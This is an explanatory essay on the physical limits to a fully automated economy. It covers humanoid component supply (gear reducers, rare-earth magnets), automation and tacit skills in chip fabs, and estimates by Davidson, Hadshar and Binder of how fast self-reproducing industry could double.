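Better hands would increase the demand for reducers. McKinsey counts 28 actuators in the body of Tesla's Optimus and another 50 in its hands. If other makers copied this design, each robot might need three times as many reducers as Denain and Rivière assume, and the limit of 5–15 million would fall accordingly. Robots with simple grippers would need fewer reducers and could still do work such as moving boxes, but they probably couldn't assemble another robot.

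### A sum for magnets

Motors in robot joints use magnets made of neydymium, iron and boron, which produce a lot of torque for their size. Emerson Alden, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, gives 2 to 4.5 kg of magnet per humanoid. About 28% of that is neodymium and praseodymium, two light rare-earth metals, so a robot with 3.25 kg of magnets contains about 0.92 kg of them. Ten million robots a year would use

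10,000,000 × 0.92 kg = 9.2 million kg.

Suppliers sold about 87 million kg of these metals in 2024, so the robots would use about 11% of that amount. For 5–15 million robots, the share would be 5% to 16%. That extra demand would strain the market, but meeting it looks easier than increasing gear production 10- to 30-fold.

The magnets also need a little dysprosium or terbium, heavier rare earths that help them withstand heat. Ten million robots would use about 12% of current supply. Robot makers do not publish the grade of magnet they use, so Alden had to assume how hot the motors run. A grade one step higher or lower could change the amount of heavy rare earths by up to half.

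China also has about 90% of the world's capacity for processing these magnets. Companies elsewhere refine about 7.8 million kg of the light metals a year, enough for 8.5 million robots only if carmakers and all other buyers used none. China also restricts exports of the heavy ones. McKinsey cites Musk as saying that a magnet shortage has already affected Optimus production.

Designers have three ways to use less of these metals:

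- Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths. Motors that use them are about 30% heavier for the same torque, which most joints could tolerate but fingers could not.
- Some motors need no permanent magnets. They draw current all the time to maintain their magnetic field, so a robot would waste power and heat up while holding still. They suit cars better, and using them there would leave more magnets for robots.
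- Higher gear ratios let a smaller motor move the same load, with a smaller magnet.

The last option saves magnets by relying more on precision gear reducers. Chinese makers tend to use large motors and little gearing instead, because magnets are cheap for them and reducers are expensive. A design that avoids a shortage of magnets can therefore worsen a shortage of reducers, and vice versa. Alden doubts that reducers limit Western robot makers at all, so the better choice may depend on where the factory is.

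### Learning curves

Robots should get cheaper as companies make more of them. A learning curve assumes that cost falls by a fixed fraction *f* each time the total number ever made doubles. After *d* doublings, the cost is

*C* = *C*₀ × (1 − *f*)ᵈ,

where *C*₀ is the cost at the start.

Unitree offers a rough example of how prices fall as more robots are sold. It sold 410 humanoids in 2024 at an average of 260,700 yuan, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*, and only a handful before that. By the end of 2025 its total had reached 5,632, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). That is about 3.8 doublings. The average price in 2025 was 167,600 yuan (about $25,000), as eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public* reports, so the price fell by 36%, or about 11% per doubling. At that rate, halving the price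 again would take six more doublings, or about 60 times as many robots.

The fall in Unitree's prices is an imperfect measure of the fall in its costs. Unitree introduced a cheaper model in 2024, so part of the price fall came from selling a different robot. Its profit margin also rose, so its costs probably fell faster than its prices. Unitree's robots are not typical of those built for factories. UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of 590.3 million yuan from full-size humanoids and related services, or about 641,000 yuan for each of the 921 it sold, nearly four times Unitree's price.

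Bank of America expects the cost of parts for a Chinese-built humanoid to fall from about $35,000 in 2025 to below $17,000 by 2030, according to Interesting Engineering. Batteries, ordinary motors and cameras should get cheaper first, because carmakers and electronics companies already buy them in large numbers. Precision gears and roller screws should take longest to get cheaper.

### From robots to replaced workers

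The number of robots can greatly overstate how much human work they replace. At 15 seconds per part, one skilled worker could apparently have done in about 250 hours, or six weeks, what all 15 humanoids at the ZhaoFeng bearing plant did in a year. UBTECH's founder, quoted by the China research institute MERICS, said humanoids in Chinese factories were only half as efficient as people.

A fairer measure multiplies the number of robots in service by the hours each one runs and by its speed relative to a person, then subtracts the work of the people who maintain them. A robot that runs 4,000 hours a year, or two full shifts, at half a person's speed does as much as one full-time employee, who works about 2,000 hours. If it needs an hour of a technician's time for every 20 hours it runs, maintenance takes 200 hours a year and the net saving is 0.9 of a worker.

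Working life determines how many such robots can be in service at once. If factories make ten million a year and each lasts eight years, the fleet levels off at 80 million and saves the work of 72 million people. If each lasts two years, the fleet levels off at 20 million and saves the work of 18 million. It stops growing after the second year because, from then on, all ten million new robots made each year replace worn-out ones.

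Rapid growth hides this problem for a while, because the robots wearing out today come from an earlier year, when factories made fewer. If output doubles every *D* years and robots last *L* years, the share of new robots that only replace old ones is

2^(−*L*/*D*).

If robots last two years and output doubles every year, replacing worn-out robots takes 25% of production. If output doubles only every five years, replacement takes 76%, or 33% if the robots last eight years. A fast-growing company could therefore report record output for years before anyone noticed that its robots wore out too soon.

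Nobody knows which case is realistic. Interesting Engineering points out that no maker has published several years of wear data, because no humanoid has been in continuous service that long. The estimated 75 Digit robots in service have averaged under 900 hours each.

An industry without people would face a stricter test, since its robots would have to do all the work of making their own replacements. At the output Denain and Rivière assume, RoboFab's staffing plan comes to about 170 hours of human work per robot. Suppose a robot lasts 1,250 hours, as long as Figure's robots ran at BMW, and works at half a person's speed. Over its life, it would do the equivalent of 625 hours of human work. Repairs would take about 60 of those hours and building its replacement 170. That leaves just under 400 hours for making the gears, motors and magnets, mining the metals and keeping the factory running.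 If those tasks took longer, the fleet would shrink.

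## Chip plants and the skills that are not written down

A humanoid needs chips to control its motors, and the AI systems that would direct it run on many more in data centres. Chips eventually fail, so an industry that could make everything else would still decline once its spares ran out. In the staged plan for a lunar industry, chips were among the last things the industry would make for itself.

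Chip plants, or fabs, also still need people, though they are among the most automated factories in the world. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, employs more than 90,000 people, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. A cutting-edge fab costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build, according to *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a post by an engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States.

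### A wafer's route through the fab

Chips are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon 30 cm across. At TSMC's Fab 18A in Taiwan, robots and driverless carts move blank wafers from the warehouse dock to the fab. The system, introduced in 2020, cut the weight that warehouse staff handled by 95%, according to TSMC's *An Admired Employer*.

Inside a fab, small hoists run along ceiling tracks and lower sealed boxes of wafers to the machines. One South Korean supplier, SEMES, had shipped 10,000 of these hoists by 2024, Digital Today reports. TSMC's transport system now connects several large fabs, according to the company's *Intelligent Operations*.

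Each layer of a chip needs a similar cycle of steps. One machine deposits a thin film and another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating, another machine etches the pattern into the film, and a cleaning step removes the residue. The fab repeats the cycle with different patterns and materials, so a wafer goes through thousands of steps over several months. A cubic foot of the air around the wafer may contain at most 10 or 100 particles of half a micron or larger. Keeping people away helps the fab stay within this limit because people shed particles.

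Between steps, instruments measure the layers and check for defects, and software uses the readings to adjust the machines. TSMC's *Engineering Performance Optimization* describes systems that detect faults, diagnose them and learn from the results. Other software tracks and routes every box.

These systems handle far more variety than the razor lines at Drachten, which each make one to three similar models. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers, using 305 technologies. This is possible because every product travels on the same kind of disc in the same kind of box, much as every experiment in Ginkgo's laboratory used a standard plate. To switch products, a fab changes the masks (the plates that carry the patterns) and the machines' settings, but the hoists and robot arms keep making the same movements.

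Other machines then cut the wafer into chips and package them. TSMC's *APM Intelligent Packaging Fab* lists automated transport, scheduling and process control for this stage too, along with "human-in-the-loop" methods, in which people check or guide the software.

### What people still do

According to the Samsung engineer, fabs that make advanced chips are already fully automated except for maintaining and repairing their equipment. That exception is large because a fab has hundreds or thousands of complicated machines. If a fab had 1,000 machines and each broke down once every 100 days on average, ten would need repairs on a typical day.

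Mistakes in this work are expensive. In the engineer's example, a robot that confuses two very similar seals and puts the wrong one in a machine could cause enormous losses. Before relying on robots, a fab would therefore want at least months of evidence that they were more reliable than technicians.

People also work out why chips fail. A fab's yield is the share of its chips that work, so at a 70% yield it throws away three in ten. A change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and some defects appear only once the fab is making about 1,000 wafers a day. Contamination, a machine that has drifted out of adjustment and variation in the material can all produce similar faults, and the sensors may not have recorded the relevant signal. Engineers then have to form a theory, change a setting and run more wafers to see whether it helped. Fabs have historically needed one to two years of this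 work for a new leading-edge process.

Even scheduling is not fully automated. TSMC's job advertisement *Intelligent Manufacturing Engineer* describes a role that involves overseeing daily operations, analysing production data and responding quickly when priorities change.

Many of TSMC's 90,000 employees do other jobs, such as research, management and sales. But a fab without its technicians and engineers would probably soon fall below Cotra's threshold of adequacy. The hoists would keep delivering wafers until the last working machine of some essential type broke down, after which the fab could finish no wafers.

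### AI in chip design and in the fab

AI could increase the supply of computing power by designing better chips or by working with robots to build more chips. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* treats these as separate feedback loops.

Design is easier to automate because it needs no robots. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite and test code, had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. Google planned to use the change in a future AI chip of its own. It was a small edit to a design that people had already optimised, and it still had to pass the usual checks for correctness.

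In fabs, AI mostly helps with control and analysis. TSMC claims that its algorithms speed up learning on new processes and reduce variation to the scale of atoms, but it doesn't say how much time they save or how often engineers overrule them. Digital Today quotes a market-research estimate that "smart monitoring" reduces the number of scrapped wafers by 22%, which is useful but provides little evidence about staffing.

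The Samsung engineer, whose job is improving yield with AI, thinks future systems might do the engineering analysis 100 to 1,000 times faster than people, but the wafers would still take just as long to make. Suppose a test run takes three months and people need another month to analyse the results. Instant analysis would shorten each round from four months to three, which would allow only a third more rounds in the same time.

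A good enough simulation could replace some of the test runs, but the engineer doubts that one is within reach, because nobody fully understands how the steps interact. As with the crushed shells in Boston, the physical test provides information that the model lacks, but here the test takes months instead of minutes.

### The machines behind the fab

A fab buys its most important machines from other companies. It needs lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the smallest features on advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tons. Assembly takes four or five months, or seven to nine including installation in the fab. Customers wait 12 to 18 months for an order.

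ASML in turn depends on specialised suppliers. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machines focus it with extremely smooth mirrors, which the German company Zeiss grinds and polishes. Fabs also need very pure gases and chemicals, since traces of metal can ruin a chip. Japanese companies make much of the light-sensitive coating that fabs use. Taiwan and South Korea have most of the leading fabs. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* names Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as likely partners of the United States if AI began to improve chip technology rapidly.

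ASML's engineers install its machines and help keep them running, and other equipment makers' engineers do the same for theirs, so TSMC's headcount leaves out many of the people its fabs depend on. These jobs may be harder to automate than the work inside the fab. A hoist in the fab repeats the same movement millions of times, but a company that sells machines at $300 million each makes too few to spread the cost of a fully automatic assembly line.

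The dependence is also circular, because lithography machines contain chips, as do the machines that polish their mirrors and purify their chemicals. To close the loop, an automated industry would have to reproduce this whole network, of which a fab full of robots would be only one part.

### If everyone in the industry vanished

Some of what these people know is tacit knowledge, skill that is not written down. In his conversation with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee imagines that every employee in the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. He says thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem.

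Cotra replies that AI systems would have learned these skills before the people disappeared, because companies could profit by training AI to do the work. Cotra also argues that AI may become good enough at learning to recover any missing skills. It could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve through experiments.

Some evidence supports the first reply. An older version of TSMC's *Intelligent Operations* says the company has combined its process experience, machine tuning and manufacturing know-how with AI. Every correction an engineer enters into such a system could also become training data. But software can learn only from what somebody has recorded. If a technician notices an odd vibration and tightens a fitting, the record may show only that the machine went back to normal.

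Lee also questions how profitable it would be to automate the remaining work. He expects fabs to have automated most routine tasks already, and asks whether they would run dramatically faster without people. If not, a company would mainly save on salaries. TSMC's average pay and benefits are about $136,000 a year, which comes to roughly $12 billion a year for 90,000 employees, about the price of one of the cheaper cutting-edge fabs. The net savings would be smaller because robots and computing also cost money.

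Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more fabs. AI companies already strain TSMC's capacity, and she expects demand to grow faster than TSMC expands. Clara Collier, the moderator, added that attempts to bring chip production back to the United States repeatedly face a shortage of trained workers. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable but suspected that the shortage was of expertise that is hard to write down, which would also be the hardest thing to automate.

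Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, worries that Taiwan's low birth rate will leave too few engineers and technicians. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt also find that a shortage of skilled people limits growth over the next decade. They think manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to allow more than 10³⁶ cumulative calculations by 2034, although they consider a large expansion plausible.

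The Samsung engineer disagrees about technicians. The post cites forecasts that 39% of technician jobs in American chip factories may be vacant by 2030 and that the country may be short 90,000 skilled technicians. But it takes only 8 to 10 weeks to train someone for an entry-level role and about two years to qualify them fully, and AI could improve the training. Both views could be right, because a course can produce a technician who follows procedures much faster than a fab can produce an expert who knows what to do when the procedures fail. A shortage of either kind of worker gives companies a reason to pursue the automation that Cotra expects.

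Her second reply depends on how quickly AI could learn from experiments. If every lesson took a three-month wafer run, ten years would allow only 40 in a row. Trying many settings at once, or testing a short sequence of steps instead of making a whole chip, speeds up learning. But some lessons require large numbers of complete wafers, and experienced teams still take a year or two to tune a new process. A very capable AI working without those teams might not need decades, but it would probably need more than a few months.

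The AI systems would also be running on existing chips while they relearned how to make new ones. They would have to restore production before too many of those chips failed, and each mistake that damaged a lithography machine would leave fewer machines for the next attempt. Learning the skills in advance would therefore be much safer.

TSMC's first plant in Arizona is a partial test of these arguments. In July 2023 the company postponed the start of production there from 2024 to 2025, saying it had too few workers with the skills to install the equipment. It sent technicians from Taiwan to help. The machines and written procedures were evidently not enough, which supports Lee's argument.

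Later events were more favourable to Cotra's argument. The plant began volume production in the last quarter of 2024. In October of that year, Bloomberg reported that the head of TSMC's American business had said the plant's yield was about four percentage points higher than that of comparable plants in Taiwan. The expertise could evidently move to a new site and a partly new workforce within a couple of years. However, it moved with experienced people, who could demonstrate the work and answer questions, and the plant used a process that TSMC had already tuned in Taiwan. The Arizona plant therefore shows that people can pass on these skills, but it doesn't show that AI could learn them from people or that anyone could rediscover them from textbooks.

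### Could chip output double every year?

An automated economy would need more chips as it grew. In the series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion*, djbinder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, models an economy in which machines do all the work and calculates that it could double in about a year. A reader objected in the comments on the first post that doubling the production of cutting-edge chips every year might be the main obstacle.

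djbinder gave two reasons to doubt this. Chips would make up only a small share of the equipment such an economy needed, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. In the model's fastest-growing economy, electronics of all kinds account for 6.4% of output, up from 1.1% today, and data centres for another 0.5%. And if a fab takes a long time to build, the economy can start more of them at once.

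The second argument works on paper, but the numbers grow quickly. If output doubles every year and a fab takes *L* years to build, the capacity under construction at any time must be

2ᴸ − 1

times the capacity already running. With a build time of two years, that is three times as much as all existing fabs. With four years it is 15 times. An economy that could build fabs in six months would need to have only 41% of its existing capacity under construction.

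Equipment makers would also face a sudden jump in demand. The Samsung engineer cites an industry forecast that capacity for advanced chips will grow by 14% a year. Ignoring replacements and improvements in the machines, suppliers therefore deliver about 14% of the existing stock each year. To double capacity every year, they would have to deliver 100% of the existing stock in the first year, about seven times as much as now, and twice that the next year. ASML, Zeiss and the makers of every other part without a substitute would all have to increase output this much.

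The reader therefore asked whether even massively increased spending could scale up such a complicated industry that quickly, and suggested that the obstacle might appear after the fourth doubling, when output would be 16 times today's, instead of the first. djbinder conceded that the model might have missed a bottleneck because chips are grouped into a larger sector. The model also assumes that the research needed for AI and robot workers is finished and that an artificial worker needs about as much computing power as a human brain. djbinder accepts that growth could slow considerably, though perhaps not for long, if it needed a thousand times more.

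Chips are a small share of costs, so an economy could pay several times more for them with little effect. That is less reassuring if the problem is time, because chips could then delay everything else, like the missing "vitamin parts" of the lunar factory.

The Samsung engineer is much more pessimistic than djbinder. The engineer estimates that an AI doing all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity from 14% a year to between 16.8% and 18.2% over the next two to three years. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of five. The engineer thinks capable humanoid robots would add little because fabs are already so automated.

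The engineer wrote the post with a lot of help from an AI model, and is fairly confident about the bottlenecks but calls the growth figure a guess. The estimate also covers only the first few years, when ASML and its suppliers would still be working much as they do today. djbinder's calculation describes an economy that has already automated those suppliers and shifted its output towards making machines. Chip production could therefore grow slowly at first and much faster later. But it seems unlikely to double in the first year, because customers already wait more than a year for a lithography machine.

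Investors could also slow the expansion. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors would rather increase spending tenfold at a time and check the returns than commit to a thousandfold increase at once. According to the Samsung engineer's post, Epoch AI finds that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the lead time. An economy without people might not have cautious investors, but it would still have to decide how many fabs to start building years before knowing how many chips it needed.

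Another reader suggested in the discussion that industry could avoid the lithography bottleneck by using older kinds of chip, which don't need EUV machines. These could control motors and factory equipment, leaving the advanced chips for AI. Older chips could also run AI models, but they would need more silicon and electricity for the same work, so the economy would have to build more fabs and power stations.

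## How fast a fully automated economy could grow

Chips are one of hundreds of industries that a fully automated economy would have to expand. Its growth rate would depend on how quickly all its factories, mines and power stations could together produce more of themselves. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes a process in which automated factories build more and better automated factories, so physical production grows ever faster. The paper, which Davidson and Hadshar call a rough research note, sets out the likely stages and makes two simple estimates of the speed.

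### From directed workers to robot factories

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers, much like Cotra's people with earpieces, but across the whole workforce. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three possible gains to get 12, which they round to about 10. Real-time advice could make the average manual worker about twice as productive, matching the best workers in the same firm. Better planning could make the average firm three times as productive, matching today's top firms. Office workers displaced by AI could double the manual workforce by joining it. A forum version of the note, *The Industrial Explosion*, adds that physical output could grow this much within a few years.

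The threefold gain from better-run firms looks too large. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (djbinder in the dispute over chips) finds that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. He thinks AI could close only about a third of the spread between plants, because the rest comes from pricing, location and measurement errors. The two figures may measure slightly different things, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

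In the second stage, robots and other machines take over all physical work, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect many specialised machines in many factories to make parts for one another, so only the group as a whole could reproduce. In the third stage, nanotechnology, very small machines do the building. They could multiply faster than larger machines because they take less time to make.

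The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast it could double in the second stage by first comparing the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints both figures in billions, which cannot be right, since *The AI Industrial Explosion* counts about $27 trillion of private plant and equipment in the United States.) At that rate, factories would take about two years to add as much value as their capital is worth. Running them day and night should roughly offset the cost of the robots that replace their workers, and better control by AI might speed them up two- to fourfold. This gives a doubling time of about a year or less.

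The second estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night could do three times as much work, and expert direction could double that, making its work worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. But that cost includes only a small share of the factory where it was made. If the owner spreads the cost of the factory over ten years while the number of robots doubles every year, each robot must carry ten times the usual share. New factories would also cost more if builders had to finish them in weeks. These corrections raise the estimate to one or two years, and removing the cost of human office work lowers it to about one year.

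The two estimates agree less closely than they appear to. The first starts at two years and the second at five months, and they reach one year only after several corrections that are guesses. The first also counts only the capital inside factories. It leaves out the power stations that supply their electricity, which need much more capital for each dollar of output.

Davidson and Hadshar define an explosion as growth whose rate keeps rising, so a steady doubling every year would not count, though it would be extremely fast. The growth rate can rise only if robots become easier to make. From learning curves in other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, the three after that three months each, and so on.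 An unlimited number of doublings would then fit within six years, which is impossible, so something must eventually limit the speed. Davidson and Hadshar use animals with brains as a rough guide to that limit. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. The comparison is loose because robots need infrastructure, such as power stations, that these animals do not have to build.

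### A two-industry economy

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, bases his estimate on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his prediction was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

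An economy with only two industries, a machine shop and a mine, shows how the calculation works. The shop needs one machine and half a unit of material to make one new machine a year. The mine needs two machines to produce one unit of material a year, so it needs one machine to supply the shop's half unit. Making one new machine a year therefore takes two machines in total, and the stock of machines grows by 50% a year.

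This is the economy's von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which it can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. It is named after the same John von Neumann who worked out how a machine could copy itself. New machines start to make others at once, so growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is

*T* = ln 2 / *g* ≈ 0.69 / *g*,

which gives 1.4 years when the growth rate *g* is 0.5. If 10% of the machines wear out each year, *g* falls to 0.4 and the doubling time rises to 1.7 years.

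The same reasoning works for any number of industries. Let *x* list the yearly output of each industry. Matrix *A* gives the goods that each industry uses up per unit of output, *D* the goods needed to replace worn-out equipment, and *B* the equipment and buildings it must have. If nobody consumes anything, then

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

All output goes into materials, repairs or growth. A computer finds the highest growth rate *g* for which some mix of industries satisfies the equation. The solution also gives that mix. In the two-industry example, half the machines are in the mine.

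### Binder's results

Binder applied this equation to 398 American industries, using tables for 2017, the most recent detailed ones. He assumed that every industry kept its current methods, except that robots and computers did the work of people. In May 2026 he revised the costs of robots and computing, which lowered the growth rates moderately. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives these revised doubling times, in years:

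| How plants run | Free labour | Central costs of robots and computing | Ten times those costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At full capacity within their current shifts | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| Staffed around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows. Data from other rich countries give similar results. With free labour and plants running as they do now, doubling takes 1.8 years in Germany and 1.0 in France. Those countries' tables are coarser, which seems to understate growth slightly.

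In Binder's central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees because it works almost every hour of the year, so the cost is $7,500 per worker replaced. UBTECH's Walker S2 costs about $180,000. If it replaced one employee, the cost per worker would be 24 times as high, so even the last column is too optimistic for today's robots. Mass production should make robots much cheaper, but they would also have to work faster and for longer hours than those now in factories.

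The growth rate depends less on robots than on what they need to do their work. A $30,000 robot that earned $30 an hour without stopping would pay for itself in about six weeks, yet the economy takes more than ten months to double. A robot can earn that money only if it has machines to operate, a building to work in and materials to work on, and these take much longer to make. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, robots are 1.4% of output, while machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17% and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%.

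The model improves on Davidson and Hadshar's estimates because its tables are detailed enough to include the mines that supply steelmakers and the power stations that supply the mines. But even 398 categories are broad enough to hide a bottleneck, as in the dispute over chips. The model also treats the economy as closed, so it assumes that American industry could make imports such as ASML's lithography machines by the average methods of their category.

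### Waiting for buildings and running out of oil

A factory uses up steel and concrete long before it makes anything. In a simple economy with one kind of machine, suppose a stock of machines makes *k* times its own number in a year, but each new machine starts work only after *τ* years. The growth rate is then the solution of

*g* = *k* e^(−*gτ*).

With *k* at 0.5, a one-year delay lengthens the doubling time from 1.4 to 2.0 years. Delays matter more in faster-growing economies. Making the machines ten times as productive would make growth ten times as fast if there were no delay, but only about four times as fast with a one-year delay.

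Binder puts the average delay at roughly half the construction time, because builders install some of the materials only near the end. He thinks robot crews working around the clock could build a factory in three to six months, compared with one to two years for most factories today. The average delay would then be two or three months.

Mines are a second source of delay, since an economy that grows quickly has to use worse deposits. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that this would fall to 0.25% by the time the economy was five times its present size. Halving the copper content means moving twice as much rock to get the same amount of copper. Below about 0.1%, most copper sits inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, so worsening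 copper ore would probably not stop growth.

Oil is a bigger problem, because building enough factories and equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. The economy would therefore probably have to run on electricity from solar panels or nuclear plants, which need more capital than oil and gas.

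The next table shows how much each change would slow growth by itself, assuming plants staffed around the clock and central cost estimates. The doubling times follow from the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

| Change | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 |
| Delays of six months for buildings and five weeks for equipment | 1.1 |
| Delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment | 1.5 |
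| Oil and gas extraction needs five times as much capital | 1.2 |
| All mining, including oil and gas, needs five times as much capital | 1.4 |
| All mining, including oil and gas, needs 20 times as much capital | 4.2 |
| Solar power with four hours of batteries, at costs projected for 2030 | 1.5 |
| Nuclear power, at costs projected for 2030 | 1.4 |

Binder has since accepted that four hours of batteries would not power industry through the night, so the solar figure is too optimistic for factories that run around the clock.

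He combines several of these changes in a final estimate, with delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, and twice as much capital needed for mining. The economy then doubles every 1.2 years if plants are staffed around the clock, or every nine months if they never stop. If people consumed about half of the output instead of reinvesting it, the doubling times would rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years.

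### Starting from today's economy

These rates apply only once the economy has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many stores and offices and too few factories that make machinery. In the two-industry example, suppose 90 of the 100 machines are in the shop and only ten are in the mine, and nobody can move them. The mine produces five units of material a year, enough for ten new machines, so most of the shop stands idle. If all the new machines go to the mine, the stock takes 2.4 years to double instead of 1.4. After that the mix is right, and the second doubling takes 1.4 years.

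Binder modelled the same problem with 71 American industries, holding household consumption at or above today's level. He measured progress by the output of utilities, because every industry needs energy and this sector is slow to expand. With plants staffed around the clock and no construction delays, energy output doubles in 2.4 years. In the cases he finds most plausible, with some delay and part of the growth going to consumers, the first doubling takes four to five years. If 50% of output is invested and new plants take half a year to start operating, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. If 30% is invested and the delay is a full year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

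Demolishing what the economy no longer needs would save a few months at most. Most of the surplus is housing, which people live in and which is of little use for building factories.

Early in the boom, more people might work in factories, because investors would compete for machinery and construction workers. Binder expects prices of physical goods to rise at first. In his model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. This is broadly in line with Epoch AI's estimates of how quickly robot makers could expand in a surge.

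The planner in this model always knows which industry to expand next, and the robots can do every job from the first day. Real investors would make mistakes, and some equipment would not work. But companies will probably have built many robots and factories before full automation arrives, which would shorten the transition.

These results make Davidson and Hadshar's first stage look even less likely to happen quickly. Ten times today's physical output would need far more steel and electricity, unless the products changed a great deal. In Binder's model, energy output takes 4.9 years to reach eight times its present level, even with robots doing all the work, no construction delays and plants staffed around the clock. Human workers with better instructions could therefore hardly raise physical output tenfold in a few years, though they could still produce much more by wasting less and running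 idle machines.

### Methods made for robots

So far, the model assumes that a robot economy would copy American industry as it was in 2017, including its offices. *The AI Industrial Explosion* drops this assumption in its third part, but still uses only existing or past methods. A company without human workers needs no payroll department, and its vehicles need no cabs. Removing such things, along with permit delays and slow construction, brings the doubling time to about nine and a half months.

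Durable machines also make less sense when the economy grows this fast. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a billionfold over the life of a machine built to last 30 years, so the machine would be a tiny part of the capital stock for most of that time. It would be better to build cheaper machines that wore out sooner and spend the savings on more machines. It is uncertain how far engineers could take this, because nobody has redesigned most equipment for such a short life.

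Older production methods could also speed up growth. A steel mill from 1947 might have employed fifty workers where a modern one employs five, but it needed less machinery for each tonne of steel. If robots supply cheap labour, the old design is better. Binder calculates that the von Neumann growth rate of American industry, excluding labour costs, has more than halved since 1947. Decades of investment in labour-saving machinery have made industry slower at reproducing its own capital.

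Combining these changes, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. The gains from removing offices and other things that only people need are the best supported. Comparing a machine made in 1987 with its modern equivalent is much harder, and he calls the whole collection a grab bag of effects. An engineer commenting on the third part suggests making most things one-fifth of their normal size, because many processes run faster at small scale. The engineer roughly estimates that a small machine shop could double in about five weeks, but this calculation covers only one workshop.

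Finally, Binder looked for an upper limit on growth with much better technology, starting with energy. If a power system takes *p* years to generate the energy needed to build it, it cannot grow faster than 1/*p* a year. For solar power built by today's methods, *p* is about 1.6 years, which caps growth at 64% a year. Most of a solar panel's weight serves to make it last for decades. Binder worked out a design with very thin panels that would last only a year but could generate the energy needed to build them, their batteries and a 1,000 km grid in about ten days. Including the factories, construction times and transport, the doubling time was between ten days and a month.

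This design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. It also sets a limit only on how fast the energy supply could grow. Robots and chips need longer supply chains, and Binder accepts that they could be slower. A doubling time of weeks is therefore a limit on what might be physically possible rather than an estimate of what an automated economy would achieve.

### If one task in twenty stays human

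Every figure above depends on full automation, and the model doesn't predict whether that will happen. Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that they may be right. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, similarly commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

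Growth could still be fast even if automation were not quite complete. Binder points out that if people had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one. Production could then grow 20-fold before it needed more people, by the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. Binder thinks AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks by then.

If output doubled every year, it would reach the 20-fold limit in a little over four years. Each further doubling with the same workforce would require the human share to halve, first to 2.5%, then to 1.25%. The last tasks to be automated are likely to be the hardest, so the share may not fall so regularly.

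As Timothy B. Lee argued in response to Cotra, the remaining tasks may also be scattered across places and trades, so freed workers could be in the wrong place or have the wrong skills. The United States has roughly 530,000 industrial machinery mechanics. If machines could do half of their work and production grew 20-fold, industry would need about ten times as many mechanics, or 5.3 million. A country that had automated most other jobs could find that many people, but training them would often take years, and production would have doubled several more times by then.

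AI could shorten the training by telling people what to do through an earpiece, as in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage. That might be enough for work that mainly needs hands. I therefore expect the scattered tasks to slow growth well before the 20-fold limit, but not to keep it near today's rate.

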